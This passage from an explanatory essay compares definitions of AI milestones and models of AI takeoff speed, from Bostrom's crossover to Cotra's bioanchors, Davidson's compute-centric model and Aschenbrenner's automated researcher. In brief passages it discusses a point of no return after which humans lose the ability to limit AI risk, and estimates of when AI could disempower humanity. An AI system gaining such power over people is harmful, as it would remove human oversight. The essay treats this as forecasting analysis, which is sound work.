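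Grace restated the crossover as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs, and used Google to show how far a company can be from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. To get noticeable feedback, Google would have to drive its employees' cars, organize their thoughts and arrange their meals, and improve all of these by 10% at once.

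AI is a better candidate for improving itself than a search engine, because it can do a large part of the research. But the search engine example shows that even an excellent product that its own developers use every day can supply very little of what they need to improve it.

A commenter on Grace's post argued that effort on promising projects increases all the time, but none of them comes to rival the rest of the world. Grace had also looked for evidence that more money speeds up research. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but she saw surprisingly little effect on the measures of technical progress, some of which were almost straight lines. She didn't investigate this single example further, so it is weak evidence against Bostrom.

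The objection to his point about content is stronger. Another commenter asked why a machine would reach human level and read extremely fast without having already read most of the internet along the way. Someone replied that machines below a certain level might be unable to read at all, but admitted that this sudden jump in ability would itself need explaining. The objection has held up well, since language models learned from huge amounts of text when they were still far below human level. Their gains from that text were part of their progress toward human level, so those gains can't also provide a sudden boost afterwards.

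### If recalcitrance rises

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, attacked the other half of the equation. He begins with constant recalcitrance and the same equation as in the worked case, which gives exponential growth. He then lets recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence:

dI/dt = (aI + P) / (bI + c)

As I grows, P and c stop mattering and the speed settles at a/b. Intelligence then grows by the same amount each year, without an explosion. In this model, the system still passes the crossover and eventually does nearly all of the work.

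Bostrom discusses how easy improvements run out, so Benthall is wrong to claim that he never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff is possible even if recalcitrance rises moderately, but that requires optimization power to rise faster still. If optimization power is only proportional to the system's intelligence, as in Bostrom's exponential example, long-run growth is slower than exponential even when recalcitrance grows only with the square root of intelligence.

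To find out whether recalcitrance really would rise, Benthall examines prediction, which he considers part of any kind of intelligence. He models a predictor that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by the rules of probability. It could improve in four ways:

- Accuracy: it can calculate its updates more exactly, but no better than perfectly.
- Speed: it can find faster algorithms, up to the limit of its hardware.
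- Prior beliefs: it has no intelligent way to improve these, since anything it learns from experience counts as data.
- Data: it can collect more and better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

He concludes that a system won't get far by changing its own algorithms, and that people who worry about AI should pay attention to access to data and hardware. He concedes that this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.

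The limits Benthall describes are real, but he doesn't show that they are close to human ability. In a 2017 analysis quoted in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, Kaj Sotala concluded that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence despite the limits to prediction. Benthall's result also applies mainly to a system that works on its algorithms in isolation. Bostrom included hardware and content among the things a project could improve, and an AI company has plenty of both. Yudkowsky had already warned against proofs of this type in 2013. A limit on an isolated program matters only if the program has to exceed it to do something important in the world.

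The dispute is also less definite than the equations suggest, because there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and a change of scale can turn rising recalcitrance into constant recalcitrance. Yudkowsky notes that in computer chess, exponentially more computing power seems to bring only linear gains in Elo, the standard rating, so recalcitrance appears to rise when progress is measured in Elo. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which the same progress is exponential.

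### Counting contributions

The crossover avoids this problem because it compares how much the system and others contribute to improving it, not how intelligent they are. This comparison was Bostrom's main addition to the idea of seed AI. Because it doesn't depend on the kind of program, the milestone still applies now that models are trained rather than written by hand. Yudkowsky's 2002 scale had already compared an AI with its own programmers, but Bostrom added everyone else whose work improves the system.

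Using the ratio requires knowing how much each side contributes, and Bostrom adds the contributions together. This works if people and AI work separately. But suppose a researcher thinks of an experiment and an AI writes the code and runs it. If research would go half as fast without the AI and stop without the researcher, the AI seems to account for half of the progress and the researcher for all of it, which adds up to 150%.

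Before-and-after comparisons of speed, like METR's at Anthropic, measure only how much AI adds to the old pace. Anthropic itself measures how much of the research Claude leads, which depends on who directs the work. These methods could give different crossover dates for the same company.

Bostrom recognized that the crossover might not have a precise date. In a note, he allows for an interval in which the system outperforms outside researchers on more and more of the tasks involved in improving it, but he doesn't explain how to weigh those tasks against each other. His mathematical definition also requires the system to dominate in every significant dimension of improvement, a condition missing from his verbal definition. An AI that did all the software research while people designed the chips might therefore meet the verbal definition but not the mathematical one.

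What counts as outside effort is equally unclear. Bostrom leaves out whatever a project inherited, so a completely isolated project receives no outside effort in his sense, even though its computers and ideas came from the whole world economy. Old books used as training data would not count, but the work of experts who write new training examples would.

It is harder to decide whether other AIs count as part of the system. Bostrom suggests treating two AIs that improve each other as parts of one larger system. If the system is defined as a single model, help from its developer's other models counts as outside help. The crossover could come much earlier if the definition includes every AI that contributes.

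## Transformative AI, a milestone defined by its effect on the world

A milestone defined by AI's effect on the world can be dated without dividing the credit for each improvement between a system and the people who work on it, as dating the crossover requires. The best-known such milestone comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that was then about to make the risks of AI a major priority. In the blog post *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that sets off "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

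Karnofsky arrived at this by asking how large an impact a cause could conceivably have. He thought that most causes could never match the most significant developments in history, but that AI might. Because the definition leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed one, which AI meets if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- Science: AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
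- Jobs: AI systems can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or over half of world wages, without help and at about the cost of employing people.
- AI-centred technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or something similar becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The jobs condition depends only on what AI can do, so AI could meet it before anyone loses a job. The other two conditions also depend on what happens afterwards and on whom people later credit for it.

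Karnofsky avoided the term "artificial general intelligence", which Wikipedia then defined as a machine's ability to perform any intellectual task that a human can. He wanted to set aside debates that don't bear on AI's impact, such as whether a machine could have feelings. He also thought that AI could change the world while lacking many human abilities. For example, it might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments but do little else. The benefits and risks of such a system might differ from those of a superintelligence. The wider term "transformative AI" also mattered for his forecast of at least a 10% chance of reaching it by 2036, because it allowed for many routes, some of which don't require copying most of what human brains do.

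Most people who came across the definition underestimated how large a change it described. Open Philanthropy later explained that it did not mean the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. On its charts of human well-being, the first industrial revolution is a far larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars. The confusion persisted, and *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* says that some writers use the term for changes on the scale of electricity and others for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution.

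### Cotra's stand-in for transformative AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described her 2020 report, "Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors", in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021). To have something she could forecast, she first defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. Output would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25, growing about 32% a year instead of 3%.

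She then imagined a single trained model that would cause this acceleration if people ran copies of it everywhere, and estimated when a project could afford the computing power to train it. She used a virtual human as a stand-in for the required capability, meaning a model that could do whatever a person can do in a remote job, about as well, quickly and cheaply. She considered this sufficient but not quite necessary, since a model with some gaps might be enough.

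Cotra started from the human brain, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second. She guessed that a transformative model would need a tenth of that if people designed as well as evolution does. But human designs tend to be worse than natural ones, as early cameras were worse than eyes, so she multiplied by about a hundred. Her estimate for the model was therefore about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the estimate for the brain.

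The harder problem was the cost of training, for which she used six hypotheses. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives these central estimates, all for the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | What sets the training cost | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
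| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but feedback takes up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for the short horizon, but feedback takes up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous activity since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

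Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power required every two to three years, that the price of computing power would halve every two and a half years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. While all three trends hold, the effective computing power a project can buy grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. A model that needs ten times as much computing power would then arrive about two and a half years later, or about four years later once spending has reached its limit. This is one reason the exact definition of transformative AI affects the forecast so little. Epoch AI's summary suggests that Cotra would have used the same anchors for a somewhat different definition.

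Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* adds that she gave it roughly a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits her with foreseeing the gains from larger models and the AI boom, but says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Her model left out AI that speeds up AI research on the way to the milestone. Tom Davidson later added it, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains.

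### PASTA and the automation of science

In 2021 Karnofsky proposed a narrower target in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. He defined it as AI, whether one system or many, that could essentially take over "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". He expected companies to develop AIs for separate roles, such as writing papers, criticizing designs and managing other AIs, until together they could do everything in research that had required a person. He again wanted to drop the "baggage" of AGI, which he thought went beyond what the argument needed.

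PASTA resembles the science condition of 2016, but Karnofsky now had a better reason for singling it out. Progress depends on new ideas, which depend on the number of minds looking for them. Today's computers help with innovation, but it is still limited by the number of people, which grows slowly. If AI took over most jobs but not research, output might jump, but people would still limit the pace of new ideas. With PASTA, more ideas would lead to more AI researchers, who would have more ideas. These researchers could also copy themselves and run at different speeds.

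This loop makes AI research especially important. The 2016 science condition covered only AI's work on a technology other than AI, but in 2021 Karnofsky thought an explosion of progress particularly likely if PASTA systems were at least as good as people at finding better and cheaper ways to make more of themselves. They might also edit their own minds and start the recursive self-improvement that Yudkowsky had imagined, but Karnofsky did not rely on that; he thought it would be enough for them to match people at making more PASTA systems.

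However, PASTA is much harder to reach than automated AI research, because it has to cover every science, including those where experiments need laboratories, patients or factories. Most AI experiments run on computers, so a company could automate all of its AI research and still be far from PASTA. If the loop can run on AI research alone, as people who expect a software intelligence explosion believe, the decisive milestone comes before PASTA.

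### Christiano's doubling times

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also used the economy as a yardstick, but for the speed of takeoff rather than its date. In his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds", he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI would already have transformed the world before anyone built powerful AGI, as he explains in *Arguments about fast takeoff*. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

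"Slow" is misleading here. Bostrom had reserved the word for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries. If annual growth doubles each year, from 3% to 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96%, output more than doubles over the four years when growth rises from 6% to 48%, before it doubles in any single year. This takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though growth rises from normal to almost 100% in five years. If growth instead quadruples each year, from 3% to 12, 48 and 192%, output rises by only about 76% in the four years before the last, and the takeoff counts as fast.

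Steady progress in AI can also count as a fast takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year while the rest stays constant. The AI part's growth rate never rises, but total output has grown by only about 12% when it begins its first one-year doubling. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, because AI was too small a part of the economy for its earlier growth to raise total output much.

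### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected to Cotra's and Christiano's use of economic growth as a metric. He argued that someone who wants to reduce the risks of AI should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce those risks. Some AI capabilities would lead to growth after a delay, and some would lead to a point of no return after a delay. Unless both the capabilities and the delays are similar, he saw no reason to expect the two events at about the same time.

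Kokotajlo thought the point of no return would probably come first, and sketched several ways in which it could:

- Cost: to transform the economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day could still be the power behind a political faction.
- Deployment: companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, which can take years. Cortés conquered Mexico in two.
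- Secrecy: rival powers might keep their best AI to themselves instead of selling it.
- Research: AI might improve research tools so quickly that, by the time the first useful inventions had raised growth, far more dangerous ones would exist.

He also pointed to European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. A reader replied that growth was already increasing by 1700. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, though he thought most of his points still held. The historical case is weak evidence anyway, since he admitted that other analogies might fit better.

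In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett pointed out that economists who study steam engines, electric motors and computers have found that a major new technology can at first reduce output, while firms pay to reorganize around it.

The best reply came from Christiano, in a conversation that Kokotajlo later described. Christiano argued that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy a system widely enough to speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. This challenges Kokotajlo's argument directly, because the argument depends on long delays. The reply is stronger for software than for robots and factories, and it doesn't apply to AI that governments or companies keep secret. Kokotajlo found it helpful but did not change his mind.

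Events so far partly support each of them. The AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing about fourfold a year, so customers do adopt AI quickly. But that revenue was only about 0.02% of world output. METR estimated that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic by the summer of 2026. The world economy was then nowhere near doubling in four years. The speedup therefore came before any large effect on growth, as in Kokotajlo's research scenario, though faster research at one company is not a point of no return.

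### Recognizing transformative AI when it arrives

This objection applies less to the original definition than to Christiano's. The original only requires AI to precipitate the transition, and Open Philanthropy noted that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been practically guaranteed by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. Cotra's version, as Kokotajlo quotes it, assumes that people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable. Under either definition, AI could be transformative even while regulations or slow adoption by customers kept it out of most of the economy.

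But both versions avoid the delay by relying on something that nobody can measure at the time. We can't observe how fast the economy would grow if everyone used a model wherever it was profitable, just as nobody in 1810 could have predicted the next century from the statistics. Someone who waits for the growth itself will know for certain, but perhaps too late to act. Anyone who uses the definition as a warning must therefore assume that large effects follow soon after the capability, which is the assumption Kokotajlo attacked.

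Filan suggested that the definition left unclear what the AI would be or do, and Cotra agreed that this was a drawback. Open Philanthropy had deliberately left open whether one program or thousands would bring about the change, and its staff used more concrete pictures when they discussed strategy. The definition also does not specify what work the AI does. AI could become transformative through new weapons without having contributed to AI research, and a laboratory could hand all of its AI research to machines while the growth figures stayed the same.

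## Automation of all cognitive tasks in Davidson's compute-centric model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measured AI by the share of human work it could take over. Like Cotra, he worked at Open Philanthropy, and he extended her forecasting method. His best guess was that about three years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

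### What AI has to be able to do

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber performs cognitive tasks when working out why a boiler has failed and deciding how to fix it, even though the repair also requires manual work. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. Suppose that people who write reports earned a total of $5 trillion a year and spent a tenth of their paid time proofreading. Proofreading would then account for $500 billion, or 1% of the roughly $50 trillion the world pays for labour.

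On this scale, AI at the 20% threshold could take over work worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that the 20% figure is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5%, and at 50% AI might already be close to transformative. At 100%, AI can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional, which is his definition of AGI. AGI in this sense could be one system or many specialized ones.

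In Davidson's model, AI can "readily" perform a task if organizations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their work, and could finish within a year if they made this a priority. AI can meet this definition before any company has installed it, but not if a company would have to spend five years rebuilding itself to use it. AI can readily *automate* the task only if there is also the computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone who does it. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones.

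Davidson thus separated what AI can do from how much people use it. The full-length *Takeoff speeds report* explains that forecasting AI's impact requires extra assumptions about regulation, equipment and the work of installing AI, which differ between fields. For instance, rules might keep AI out of hospitals without slowing a company's own software research. Economic growth can also come too late to serve as a warning, as Kokotajlo had argued. But Davidson concedes that his percentages are hard to measure and might turn out to be "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality".

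Davidson's estimate of AI's progress in 2023 shows how hard his automation thresholds are to measure. He noted that people valued the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion, whereas automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, and concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of them. But sales depend on adoption, which his thresholds exclude by definition.

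### From computing power to automated tasks

The model is "compute-centric" because it ties every level of ability to an amount of training compute. Davidson started with Cotra's estimates based on biological anchors and raised them tenfold, because doing all cognitive tasks is harder than transforming the economy. His median requirement for full automation was 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms count as extra effective compute:

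effective compute of the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

He then estimated how much less effective compute would be enough for 20% of tasks. His best guess for this gap was a factor of 10,000, which puts the 20% threshold at 10³² FLOP. The evidence in the *Takeoff speeds report* is weak and points in different directions:

- Language models: GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them, which makes the gap about 100,000.
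- Brain size: a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger might add 110. That could turn someone who can do few paid tasks into someone who can do nearly all of them. A model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute to train, so the gap would be only 100.
- Uneven abilities: a calculator multiplies seven-digit numbers better than anyone but can do little else. AI might likewise be able to do many tasks long before it can do the rest, which would widen the gap.
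- Half-automated jobs: it is awkward to fit AI into the middle of a person's work. Companies might therefore gain little from AI until it can do almost the whole job, which would narrow the gap.

Davidson considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. The brain estimate deserves the least weight because it extrapolates a correlation among ordinary human brains to a brain ten times the size and treats intelligence as a single scale.

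The thresholds for other shares of tasks come from a fixed curve through these two points, which Davidson calls "pretty hacky". With his best guesses, it gives these values:

| Share of cognitive tasks | Training compute (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 20% | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ |

### How AI speeds up its own development

Each time AI crosses one of these thresholds, it takes over more of the research that improves software and chips. In the simplest version of the model, research input is

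I = L^(1−f) · C^f

where L is human labour, C is the effective compute that runs AI workers, and f is the share of tasks that AI does. When f is 0 only people matter, and when f is 1 only AI does. When f is a half, doubling the AI labour raises research input by 41%.

The full model adds bottlenecks. If AI takes over half the tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half, which doubles output. AI can also do far more of its half than people did, which Davidson guesses could multiply output by up to another factor of four. The total speedup is therefore between 2 and 8 times. If AI takes over a share f of the tasks, the speedup is between 1/(1 − f) and 1/(1 − f)³.

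Amdahl's law caps the speedup from automating a fraction f of the work at 1/(1 − f), which is the minimum speedup in Davidson's model. The law applies when a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. Davidson instead assumes that more of one kind can partly make up for a shortage of another, as when thousands of automated tests save a researcher some hours of checking. This is plausible, but he had only loosely relevant evidence for how much one kind of work can replace another.

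Better software makes the largest training run more effective, so the next AI can do more tasks, and it lets a laboratory run more AI workers on the same chips. Better chips have the same two effects once factories have made them. AI also enlarges the whole economy, which can then pay for more chips. Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, and that spending on AI then grows faster.

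Diminishing returns work against this. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures them by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers need a year to double the total research. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If r is 1, software efficiency has also doubled, so the same chips can run 2,000 AI researchers, who again need a year. If r is 1.25, Davidson's central estimate, the chips can run nearly 2,400, who need about ten months. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, as in Chan and colleagues' account of the feedback loop.

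Davidson estimates that r is only just above 1. He halved the 2.5 that image recognition data implied because he expected slower progress towards general AI. In his model, r also falls as software approaches physical limits, so an explosion would eventually end.

### Crossing the gap in about three years

Davidson first calculated how long a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take if AI did not help speed up progress. He expected spending on chips to grow by 22% a year and software efficiency by 31%. Together with better chips, this multiplies effective compute by ten about every two and a half years. Developers can also use a larger share of the world's chips for their largest training run, which adds another factor of ten within about three years, but no more after that. The other sources have to supply the remaining factor of 1,000, which takes about seven and a half years.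 Davidson rounds this to eight.

A full simulation with more realistic delays and bottlenecks, but still without AI's help, gave 12 years. When Davidson let AI contribute to research and the economy, the time fell to five years.

He then ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing inputs at random from the ranges he found plausible. The gap can't be wide if full automation is not far beyond existing AI, so the typical gap in these runs was about 2,000, which shortened the time to cross it to four years. In some runs, AI research was also easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI was already doing much of the research by the time it could do 20% of all tasks. This lowered the median to 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

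Davidson's three-year estimate depends at least as much on his guess about the size of the gap as on the feedback loop. If the gap were only a factor of 100, people could cross it in two to three years without any help from AI, mostly by using more of the world's chips for one training run.

The date of full automation depends mainly on the training requirement. With Cotra's anchors, the median date was 2043, ten years earlier than in her own model. But those anchors now look too high, since they also produced her forecast of the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten considers no longer plausible. Davidson had already tried a lower median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP in 2023. With that requirement, the model reached full automation in 2034 and took 1.7 years to go from 20% to 100% automation.

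His software estimate was also cautious. He assumed efficiency would double every 2.2 years, but *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his post about a draft of the report, cites studies of image recognition that found doubling times of 10 to 16 months. If efficiency doubled every year, his first calculation would give a little over five years instead of seven and a half, without counting any help from AI.

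### AI research as a separate quantity

Davidson's model tracks the share of tasks AI can automate in software and hardware research separately from the share it can automate in the whole economy. He assumed that research tasks need somewhat less training compute, so AI could automate all of them before it could automate all other work. He thought that when AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it might do 40% of those in AI research and speed that research up about 1.8 times.

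The median time from 20% to 100% automation is 4.3 years for research tasks and 2.9 years for the economy. The research period is longer because it starts earlier and includes years in which AI helps only a little and progress is slower.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects AI companies to use new AI abilities in their own research almost at once, because regulation would apply less strongly there than elsewhere. A company might even keep its best AI for research instead of selling it. He gives a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before it could disempower humanity.

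Computing power is also unlikely to hold AI research back at this stage, because so few people do that research. Davidson calculated that by the time a developer could train AGI, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of it, compared with tens of thousands of people working on the software of leading AI systems. A slightly weaker AI could compensate by running in huge numbers or thinking for longer. He guessed that this could cut the training requirement for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and possibly more.

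Research in the model includes chip design, so a laboratory that handed all its software research to AI would not have reached 100% automation if people elsewhere still designed its chips.

### Strange results and missing tasks

Raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks in the model lowers it for the easiest ones, because of the curve that links compute to tasks. This is odd, since a higher estimate for the hardest tasks should leave the easy ones unaffected. If the requirement for full automation rises from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP while the 20% threshold stays at 10³², the 5% threshold falls from 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹, and investors recognize AI's potential about two and a half years sooner.

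This happens because the gap alone determines the spacing of all the thresholds, so stretching the upper part of the curve also stretches the lower part. This is partly reasonable, since evidence that hard tasks differ widely in difficulty is also weak evidence that easy ones do. But someone might have good reason to revise only their view of the hard tasks. A modified curve that keeps the lower thresholds fixed removes the odd result and lengthens takeoff in this example from 8.6 to 11 years.

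A similar problem affects one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner. The reasoning is that a wide gap makes useful AI available early, so it has longer to speed up research. This holds in the model if only the gap changes, but in reality, whatever slows takeoff might also make early AI less useful. For example, if jobs are hard to divide between people and machines, AI will be slow to take over the remaining tasks and will also help less in the meantime. The same model can put AGI later if the gap is wider, bottlenecks are stronger, and longer thinking can't substitute for training.

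The model also fixes its list of tasks as of 2020. Davidson notes that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, mostly in farming, with methods that fell far short of automating all of them. AI could similarly gradually automate the tasks of 2020 while people moved on to new ones. He suggests including the expected new tasks in the training requirement, but users would then have to predict the future of work before running a model meant to help predict it. The same problem affects research, where the job of supervising dozens of AI agents hardly existed in 2020.

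Other assumptions make progress in the model smoother than real progress might be. The model has no separate input for training data, and it assumes that people move to other work as soon as AI takes over their tasks. In the model, AI also improves continuously with compute and research, although Davidson put the chance of a substantial jump around the human level at about 6%. To account for such omissions, he widened the range of his personal forecast to a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years, but kept his median at three years.

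Davidson doesn't list the tasks, which is the most serious problem with using his thresholds as milestones. His examples range from proofreading a document to generating a strategy for a stated objective, and the *Takeoff speeds report* breaks such tasks down into ever smaller ones until AI either can or can't do each one. It doesn't explain where to stop dividing, or who would test whether a company could install the AI profitably within a year, so two well-informed people could apply the definition to the same AI and disagree about whether it had reached 20%. METR's time horizon has many faults, but METR does measure it by running models on a set of tasks.

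### From the whole economy to AI research alone

Epoch AI, which programmed Davidson's simulation, released a related model called GATE in 2025. GATE also ties the share of tasks that AI can automate to effective compute. The main change is that investment in chips and research now depends on expected returns, whereas Davidson guessed how fast spending would grow before and after the world recognized AI's importance. This is more principled, but it can mislead if real investors are less far-sighted than the ones in the model. GATE's end point is still automation across the economy, so it has the same difficulty defining tasks as Davidson's model.

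Davidson later moved to a narrower milestone, AI that can fully automate AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson examined whether progress would keep accelerating after that point without more chips. They concluded that it plausibly could, because the available estimates suggested that returns to software research were high enough. They took seriously the months needed to train a new model and the compute needed for experiments, but thought that AI researchers might find ways around both obstacles.

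Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

The milestone in the Forethought papers doesn't require weighting tasks by 2020 wages or judging whether AI can do jobs outside AI research, and a single company could reach it. But it is all-or-nothing, whereas the 2023 model could describe a laboratory where AI did 40% of the research. The Forethought papers start measuring only once people have nothing left to contribute, and a good deal of the acceleration might already have happened by then.

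## The drop-in remote worker and the automated AI researcher in 2024

Davidson measured AI by the share of tasks it could do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, measured it by whole jobs in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of his series Situational Awareness (June 2024). His "drop-in remote worker" is an AI agent that joins a company, gets to know it as a new employee would, messages its colleagues and uses their software. It can also independently complete a project that would take a person weeks. He expected something like it by the end of 2027.

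"Drop-in" refers to how little the employer has to change. Aschenbrenner thought fitting weaker AI into a business would take a lot of tedious work, and that the drop-in worker might arrive before most companies had finished it. The economic value of AI could then jump, because employers could hand over their remote jobs to it.

### How Aschenbrenner reached the remote worker

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He attributed the progress between them to three sources and projected each of them to the end of 2027:

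- Compute: the computing power used to train leading models had grown about threefold a year. He thought another factor of 100 very likely and a factor of 1,000 plausible.
- Algorithms: efficiency had also grown about threefold a year. He expected another factor of about 100, with a range from 10 to 1,000.
- Unhobbling: this is his word for removing obvious limitations that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a model solves harder mathematics problems if it can work step by step instead of answering at once.

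The first two multiply to give effective compute. His best guess was that it would grow by another factor of 100,000, about as much as it grew between GPT-2 and GPT-4. But the growth in compute that he called very likely gives a factor of only 10,000, so his guess depended on the larger increase. He also warned that progress could stall if developers ran out of text to train on. His inference from effective compute to a level of ability is weaker still, since it relies on the comparison with schoolchildren, which he admitted was flawed.

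Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to supply the intelligence and unhobbling to turn it into a worker. He thought models in 2024 had three limitations. They knew nothing about the company that used them, like an employee five minutes into the first day. They also couldn't operate a computer as people do or think about one problem for long.

To illustrate how much models might gain from thinking longer, he assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a few hundred tokens, roughly what models could then use coherently, equal a few minutes of human work, and millions equal several months. If the trade-off between thinking longer and training more resembled one that a researcher had measured for the board game Hex, this 10,000-fold increase in tokens might help as much as 1,000 times more training compute.

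Models learned to think for much longer, but Aschenbrenner's conversion of tokens to human working time proved wrong. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a METR task that takes a person an hour. At Aschenbrenner's rate, that many tokens would equal two days to four weeks of full-time work.

### Why one job might be enough

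Aschenbrenner used "AGI" for AI that can do practically every remote job, and also for AI that can do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer. His argument for rapid progress requires only the second kind. In the next essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he described the AI researcher's job as reading the literature, thinking of new questions, running experiments to answer them, interpreting the results and starting again.

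All of this work happens on computers, so automating it requires neither robots nor biology laboratories. AI developers also know the job well and have a strong incentive to automate it. The automated researchers can then work on whatever still prevents AI from doing other jobs. This makes the automated researcher a much narrower target than Karnofsky's PASTA.

He also argued that the job isn't especially hard, because some of the biggest breakthroughs look simple. One of them amounts to adding the input of a step in a neural network to its output. However, an idea that is simple to write down can still be hard to find, because it takes research taste to pick it out from thousands of equally simple ideas that don't work.

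### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner estimated that a company could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers by about 2027. He used these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for running models | Tens of millions of Nvidia A100s or their equivalent | Guess, from the expected growth of training clusters |
| Cost of a chip for an hour | $1 | Rough cost in 2024 |
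| Tokens per dollar | 33,000 | Price of GPT-4 Turbo in 2024; he guessed that far better models would cost about the same |
| Human thinking | 6,000 tokens an hour | Guess |
| Share of chips left for AI researchers | Half | Assumption; the rest run experiments |

Thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour (30 million × 33,000). Dividing by 6,000 gives 167 million people, and half of that is 83 million, which he rounded up. With ten million chips, the answer would be 28 million.

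A trillion tokens an hour was realistic. Epoch AI estimated that in the autumn of 2025 OpenAI was already producing about 19 trillion a day, or 0.8 trillion an hour, with the equivalent of only 480,000 H100s, a newer Nvidia chip. Aschenbrenner therefore greatly underestimated how many tokens a chip could produce.

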